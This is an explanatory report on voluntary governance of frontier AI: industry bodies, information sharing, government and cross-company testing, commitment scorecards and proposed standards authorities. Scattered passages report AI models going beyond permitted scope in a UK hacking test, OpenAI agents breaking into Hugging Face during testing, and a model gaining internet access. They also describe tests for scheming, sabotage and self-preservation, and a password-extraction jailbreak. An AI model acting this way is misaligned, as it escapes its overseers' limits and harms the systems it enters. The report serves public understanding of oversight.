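Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a new member must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The board has one executive from each of the six companies and no outside directors. Anthropic has tested models from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier models, but none of those developers is a member.

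The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That can pay for a small staff to write guidance, but probably not for testing every major model the Forum's members release. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports by the end of July 2026. These set out good practice on matters such as red teaming, but the Forum has announced no penalty for members that ignore them.

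The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by its founders and several philanthropies. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grantee built a test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, with 322 questions, many of which include photographs. Another wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Like the SNP Consortium's map, these tests remain useful to a developer when its rivals use them too.

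### Warnings that only members see

In March 2025 the six members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three categories it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or a model's own autonomous action

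Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. A company that hears about a new jailbreak, for example, can strengthen its filters or add the jailbreak to its tests, but can't use the information to improve its product in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that these limits, along with legal safeguards for trade secrets and antitrust compliance, are meant to let competitors talk candidly.

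The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had "successfully shared" information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had used some of it to write guidance on prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Members were still sharing only with one another, although the Forum planned to bring in other developers.

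Outsiders can't check much of this, because the Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or what anyone changed as a result. The February report could have been worded the same way if one company had sent every warning and the other five had only read them. The Forum also describes the agreement as enabling members to share, which is weaker than requiring it, so a member that kept a serious flaw to itself might not be breaking any rule.

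The Forum has a reasonable case for secrecy. It argues that companies will share less if they fear a fine, a lawsuit or a competitor's advantage, and it doesn't want a company that tells a rival about a problem to be automatically required to tell a regulator too. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, also keeps its reports confidential, but it inspects its members. The Forum could at least publish the number of warnings in each category without revealing how to attack a model. The NIH describes every known violation of its data rules without exposing the data.

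### How much to publish about a biological test

The Frontier Model Forum has gone furthest towards a disclosure rule in biology, where a detailed test report could itself help someone build a weapon. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a report by who should see them.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The question the test asked, the participants' expertise, the main findings, the study's limitations |
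| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full account of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and detailed results |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific flaws that someone could exploit, training data, private test questions |

Suppose a developer recruits 40 novices to plan laboratory work on a virus, half using its model and half using only the internet. Under these tiers, the developer would tell the public how the trial worked, how much biology the novices knew and roughly how much the model helped. Other developers might learn which steps the model helped with. If one way of wording a request reliably got past the safeguards, only the developer and perhaps a government agency would know about it. The Forum suggests that the developer could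 share such a flaw more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

This is controlled access, like the NIH's two tiers for genetic data, except that in the Forum's scheme the right tier can depend on the result. The model's identity, the example tasks, the analysis method and the headline findings are public by default, but a developer may withhold them if the results are too alarming. The information readers most need is therefore the most likely to be missing, as it was when drug companies published only their successful trials. A reader who finds no result for a new model can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld an alarming result.

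The Forum's brief reports an argument that partly addresses this. Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and, if it is true, the details give attackers little to exploit. Developers could also announce their tests in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials do, so that readers would notice if a result were missing.

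The experts disagreed about how much developers should reveal about elicitation, the extra effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Many thought these details should be public, but the Forum put them in tier 2. The details can greatly change a score. In cybersecurity tests, for example, a tester may let the model attempt each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.95¹²) and a 79% chance in 30. Two companies could therefore truthfully report 46% and 79% for equally capable models.

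The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic reported cybersecurity results for 30 attempts and OpenAI for 12. Both described some of the tools they gave their models. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts, and DeepSeek reported no tests for dangerous capabilities.

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard meant to make results like these easier to judge, starting with chemistry and biology. It sets out what a system card should report about each test and includes a template that outsiders can compare with the finished card. The AI Evaluator Forum, formed later that year by independent testing organisations, drew up minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including the testers' independence and their access to the model. Both standards resemble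 MIAME, the reporting rule for gene-expression experiments, except that no journal or other gatekeeper rejects a system card that falls short.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

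OpenAI tested whether the models put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, and schemed (pursued a goal deceptively). In one test of the first behaviour, the hidden instructions contained a password, and a user tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. The two Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on that test.

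The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, although they matched o3 in one scenario once OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's mistakes. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models in simulated situations involving misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

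OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison. Each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had written to trick particular OpenAI models, so Claude's good score may partly reflect that the attacks were designed for other models. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose their own tests and set no pass mark, unlike the genome laboratories that checked one another's sequence against an agreed error limit.

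The exercise could not have delayed a release, because all the models were already public. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was less prone to flattery and harder to misuse. OpenAI also said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, so the exercise may have confirmed its priorities more than it changed them. Still, two direct competitors published unflattering results about each other without an obvious quarrel. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, so the effort involved probably isn't the only reason such exchanges are rare.

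The closest thing to a repeat was a one-sided exercise that summer. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to find out when AI agents would act against people's wishes, using at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and did not describe the work as joint. Anyone with ordinary access can test a released model, just as anyone could download and check the public genome sequence, so developers don't need an agreement to do it. They do need a rival's consent to test its unreleased models or remove its models' safeguards.

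### Government testers get in earlier

Developers have given that kind of access to governments more readily than to competitors. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI date from May 2026. xAI is outside the Forum, but Forum members Amazon and Meta were not among the five companies named.

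By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. These are much better conditions than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other. But the public learned only the number of evaluations, not which models did badly or whether a developer changed anything. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples.

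CAISI's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests, has produced more public detail. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the agency's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly. The best got about 67% right. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

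An executive order in June 2026 added a separate, classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses the secret threshold, the government asks a participating developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to its first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres that take no money from developers do the assessment instead. It also criticises the order for giving no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

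A White House official told Reuters on 3 August that the tests were ready, but gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a published cyberattack test would soon be useless, but it is harder to justify secrecy about who takes part and what happens after a bad result. Later in September, technology executives signed a further voluntary framework at the White House, which Leong (2026) describes as self-regulation in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

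Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. With its American counterpart, it tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release in late 2024. A wider network of government institutes has also run joint exercises, mainly to learn how to get consistent results across countries and languages rather than to approve particular models.

In a July 2026 test, AISI told models to break into three connected computer systems in a simulated network and named other systems as off limits. AISI alerted OpenAI to a problem on 3 August, nine days after the test began. OpenAI later disclosed that AISI had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Disclosure worked as it should in this case, but a developer with no duty to publish can also stay silent, and the public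 would have no way of knowing.

### Scoring the White House promises

The eight promises of 2023 covered testing, sharing information, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, publishing reports, and two kinds of research. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

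They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items, using the wording of the commitments. For each item, they looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company that kept a promise privately got no credit, although only one of the eight promises required it to publish anything. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, which may be lower than actual compliance.

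The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a body for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its testing covers all the risks listed in the promises | 2 |
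| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored highest on commitments that served their interests or took little effort. Reporting a model's capabilities also advertises it, and every company earned the point for belonging to an information-sharing body by being a member of a consortium run by the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that shared information with the government, got credit for their testing agreements.

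Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that doesn't match the company scores it describes.) Companies may have good reason to keep security details private, but Wang and colleagues argue that most could probably disclose more without making the weights easier to steal, since at least one company met each item in this category. Half the companies also scored zero on their promise to reward people for reporting flaws, which is harder to excuse because a reward scheme works only if people know it exists.

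The 53% average is also too generous in some respects. Companies scored 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produced either and still got all four points for labelling, which made up 13% of the total. Other items were so vague that almost anything could count. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

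It was unclear even which models the promises covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that released a slightly weaker model could argue that the promises did not cover it. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on how to meet such promises. But it admits only companies with a safety record, and several of the other ten do little frontier development. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already had practices closer to the promises. They did not score conduct before July 2023, so their results can't show how much the promises changed what companies did.

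### Seoul and the later scorecards

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't keep a model below that level, it would not develop or deploy it.

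Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, or 60% of the twenty signatories. That is a better record than companies had on most of the demanding White House promises. It is much harder to check whether a company would abandon a model, because the company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

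Later scorecards show little sign of steady improvement. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 items, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the items and the companies rated. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, gave no company more than a C+ in either of its two 2025 safety indices. Neither organisation has any power over the companies except to embarrass them. Embarrassment worked on genome centres partly because their funders were present.

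### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it didn't have the necessary safeguards ready in time. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

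This is the hold-out problem, and Anthropic's argument has some force. But it assumes that rivals would not slow down in response and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic has a large commercial interest in believing both. The revised promise also lets the company decide for itself whether it is in the lead.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change, and the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, so critics could see exactly what it had removed. Still, rivals and the public can place little reliance on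 a promise that a company can withdraw when competition makes it hard to keep.

### OpenAI pauses without an agreement

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported. A broader pause followed after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

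The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, because no rival had agreed to stop at the same time. A leading developer can evidently halt its most important work for eleven days and remain competitive. The pauses are much weaker evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which would give competitors time to overtake the developer.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, what had gone wrong and when it was safe to resume, as the bird-flu researchers did in 2012. It published its reasons and the new procedures, but no outside body had to agree that they were adequate. It paused in response to particular problems and has not promised to do so again.

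### Did any of this change a release?

| Activity | Shared privately | Published | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum information-sharing | Warnings among six companies | General progress reports | None named |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Models with some safeguards relaxed | Both companies' findings | None, since the models were already public |
| CAISI evaluations | Unreleased models and test results | The number of evaluations | None named |
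| OpenAI's pauses | Not known | Dates, reasons and new procedures | Training stopped, effect on releases unclear |

The best evidence that testing has changed a release comes from companies acting on their own. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that some developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. These developers were following their own safety frameworks, which the Seoul commitments had encouraged and the Forum had helped to develop. The shared promises may therefore deserve some credit, although Anthropic and a few others had frameworks before Seoul.

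A company that delayed a model after a private warning would have little reason to announce it, so some effects of these warnings may be hidden. The same secrecy would hide cases where a company received a warning and released the model anyway. Outsiders could tell the two apart if developers published a dated record of each test, who received the result and what the developer then decided. The record could leave out dangerous details. New disclosure laws may make some of this information public, but none of the voluntary agreements requires developers to publish such a record.

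## Who could run a standards body for frontier AI, and what could it enforce?

No agreement that frontier developers have signed so far gives anyone the authority to make them test a model, publish the result or act on it. By the end of 2026, there were several ideas for a body that might get some of that authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own. The White House had persuaded six companies to sign a set of commitments, and researchers had proposed an international consortium in which independent scientists would do much of the testing.

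The table compares these with FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis used FINRA as his model when he proposed an AI standards body in July.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported plan) | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Scientists' evaluation consortium (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all US brokerage firms, by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, others undecided | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Developers and independent evaluators |
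| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with a federal agency's approval | The authority itself | The White House and the companies | The members |
| Who tests or inspects | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | The companies and their outside evaluators | Mainly the independent evaluators |
| Who pays | Member firms | Probably the developers | Probably each company | Funders still to be found |
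| After a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not announced | No announced penalty | Whatever the developers agree in advance |

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from Congress. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA drafts the rules and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve any major change. FINRA can demand a member's records and question its staff. A firm that breaks the rules faces a fine, suspension or expulsion, and can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

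When FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, Alpine sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation may not use government power without government supervision. So if Congress wanted to give an association of AI developers the power to shut a company out of the market, it would probably have to have a federal agency supervise the association.

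Even with these powers, FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. His brokerage was a member, but he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that could examine models only before their release would similarly miss models that developers use internally.

### A standards authority run by developers

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be something like FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, but without an agency like the SEC supervising it. Nobody had reported a launch by 5 December.

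Most of what outsiders know about the plan, including the tentative name, the tasks and the possible leaders, comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Hassabis has published his own proposal, but OpenAI and Anthropic may not have accepted its details.

The companies turned to self-regulation after a federal plan failed. The White House considered a body run jointly by government and industry and drafted an executive order for it, according to 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government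 got further involved. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration, which is compatible with 李's account.

The authority's reported tasks go well beyond the guidance that the Frontier Model Forum publishes. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify the people and firms that audit developers. It would also specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, which may be its most useful task because so many of those promises are too vague to check. For example, it could turn a promise to test for cyberattack risks into a list of required tests.

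The incident rules would need similar detail. During a safety test in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A useful rule would specify whether such a break-in counts as an incident even if it does no lasting damage, who must be told, and within how many days.

Certifying auditors would not make them independent if developers still chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group hired auditors as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

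Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The Standards Authority could adopt all of them by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself, but nobody has reported that it plans to.

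The working group has not settled whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does, but some members doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. A private body would struggle to match some of CAISI's advantages, such as its access to classified facilities. If both tested the same model and reached different results, someone would have to decide which result counted.

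It is also unclear which companies the rules would cover. The authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. According to 李, the first round would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This narrower scope would make the authority easier to start, but it would at first exempt some of the companies most sceptical of it.

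The choice of leaders will affect how independent the authority looks. Candidates for senior posts reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would help write standards for a company he has close ties to. The working group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its list.

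### What a private body could enforce

The companies have not said what powers the authority would have. Member developers could sign contracts that let it inspect their test records, publish failed results or collect fines, and courts would normally enforce such contracts.

Without a law, however, the Standards Authority could not force Meta to join, make nonmembers hand over documents, or keep an expelled company out of the market. A brokerage that loses its FINRA membership can no longer deal with the public, but a developer that left the Standards Authority could continue to release models.

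Expulsion would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. Suppose a developer fails a test and will be expelled if it releases the model without fixing the problem, which would take a month and cost it $300 million. It will probably fix the model if banks, hospitals and government departments that spend $2 billion a year with it buy only from members, but it may well prefer expulsion if the buyers who insist on membership spend only $100 million a year. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has authority partly because a plant could hardly get insurance without membership, and the reported plan for AI includes nothing comparable.

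State law could give the Standards Authority's rules some indirect force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If a company wrote one of the authority's rules into its framework and then broke it, California could sue the company.

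This sanction is limited because a million dollars is very little to the largest developers. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Still, the law turns some voluntary promises into public ones that a prosecutor can enforce. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the act will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

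### The White House's Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the commitment: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies are to adopt controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They must give their oversight staff enough authority to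 prevent models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators are to make their own assessments, and an independent committee of the board will review internal reports on how well the controls work.

If a model found a way out of its test environment, for example, the controls should block it or raise an alarm, and the safety staff should investigate. The outside evaluator would examine why the controls had failed, and the directors would read a report. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. Under the reported terms, a board committee might have heard those concerns, but a company wouldn't have to tell the public or its rivals what the evaluators found.

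According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the White House has since set deadlines for companies, which should have internal safety teams and agreements with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make these promises easier to check than most of the White House promises of 2023, because a company either has a compliance committee or it doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether the committee is any good, and a company that already had a safety team could meet part of the first deadline without changing anything.

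Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to treat broken safety promises the same way.

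Private lawsuits are another possible sanction. In a negligence case, a court may consider what careful companies in the industry normally do. A developer that had promised independent audits, skipped them and then caused harm would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But lawsuits come after the damage, and the plaintiff has to show that the developer caused it.

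The White House got signatures from companies that may not sign up with the Standards Authority, including Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised against a standards body, and he told reporters that the White House agreement was only "a start". Meta may have signed because the commitment required less, or because refusing a president is riskier than refusing a group of competitors. The federal government buys AI services and decides whether Nvidia can export its best chips, so it can reward or punish these companies.

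Such pressure is unpredictable, however, because it depends on what the president wants at the time. The present administration has made clear that it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and a threat to regulate works poorly when the person making it opposes regulation.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

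A British initiative is looser still. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. After further private talks, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced ten principles on 4 December. They call for human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", but their stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

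LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation says only that people from these companies took part. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no list of signatories. The principles are norms, and it is unclear which companies have accepted them.

### Scientists as testers

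Some researchers want independent scientists to have a formal role in testing. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium that would include developers and independent evaluators. They worried that testing involved too few kinds of evaluator, misdirected effort and bad incentives. The consortium would coordinate testing and help developers respond together to dangerous results. They suggested consulting the people affected, holding workshops and then seeking funding. The independent testers' AI Evaluator Forum is a partial step in this direction, but it is not a joint body with developers.

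Alaga and Schuett set out what a joint response might look like in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If one company's model fails a test for a dangerous capability, that company pauses some of its research and the others hear about it. They pause related work too, everyone studies the problem, and the companies resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure
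- the companies agree in advance on when they will all pause
- one auditor tests every company's models, and the companies agree to pause if any model fails
- the law requires the tests and the pause

The version with a single auditor would suit a scientists' body. The auditor could apply the same test to every model, and no company would have to trust a rival's account of its results. But a company would still have to honour its promise to stop work when the auditor reported a failure, perhaps weeks before an important launch. Such an agreement among competitors also raises questions of competition law.

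A less ambitious idea is for scientists to reach a consensus at a conference and leave others to enforce it. More than 100 researchers took part in a 2025 meeting that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They agreed on problems to study, such as how to assess risks and how to control systems after release, but not on a test that models must pass. A later conference could agree on something more specific, such as how many attempts a model should get in a cybersecurity test.

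A conference could enforce its own rule by rejecting papers that ignored it, much as journals rejected papers on unregistered clinical trials. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. But frontier developers don't need a conference to accept their most important documents. They publish system cards on their own websites, and their models sell just as well without a paper.

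Lilian Coral's proposal for a Bermuda-style meeting has a similar problem. The scientists who proposed daily release at Bermuda ran their own laboratories and had their funders' support, whereas most leading AI scientists work for companies and have no authority to commit their employers.

AI researchers have some power as employees because companies compete fiercely for them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and another researcher, formerly at Google DeepMind, publicly backed his concerns. One resignation mostly causes bad publicity, but if several hundred senior researchers agreed not to work on any model whose developer had skipped an agreed test, the companies would find them very hard to replace. Nobody knows whether enough researchers would keep such a promise when they could lose their jobs and valuable shares.

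A body run by scientists would also need access to unreleased models without their safeguards, as CAISI often gets, and enough computing power to run them many times. To learn why a model behaves as it does, the scientists may also need its weights and training records.

Scientists mostly get access to unreleased models because a developer invites them, and the developer can stop inviting them after an embarrassing report. Developers could give up some of this control by contract. For example, they might promise to give the consortium every major model four weeks before release for the next three years, and to let it publish its findings after removing dangerous details. A government that already has access could also bring in outside scientists.

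Law is the most reliable way to get access to models for testing. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand the access they need. This would not be a voluntary body, because the experts' power comes from the Commission, but it lets scientists test models without depending on a developer's goodwill.

### Expertise, speed and the missing law

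Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know the most about the technology, employ the people who understand how to get the best performance out of a model, and can see problems before outsiders do. Hassabis thinks industry should provide most of the money for a standards body, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. Government testers have smaller budgets and lower salaries than developers.

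This is a good reason to involve the developers' staff in designing tests, but not to let the developers decide who passes. At INPO, for example, the industry helps write the standards, but the institute makes the final decision. A standards body can also take industry money and stay independent if companies can't withhold the money when they dislike a result. FINRA's members, for example, have to fund it even when they disagree with its decisions.

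Another advantage is speed, since companies can agree on a test in weeks and revise it when models improve, while a legislature may take years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional task force's principles and legislative proposals on AI. A detailed statute could also become obsolete.

The record so far is less impressive than the argument. Nearly five months after Hassabis published his proposal, the Standards Authority had apparently not launched. The companies signed the Joint Commitment much more quickly, but it leaves most of the detailed rules for later. A law also doesn't have to contain the tests. The Securities Exchange Act, for example, leaves most of the detail to FINRA and the SEC, which can change a rule without going back to Congress.

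Supporters also point out that waiting for Congress means having no national rules in the meantime. Congress remains at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation, so the realistic alternative to a voluntary body may be no federal rules at all. This argument is strong at the federal level but weaker for the industry as a whole, since California's SB 53 passed more than a year ago and the EU has its AI Act.

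### The risk of capture

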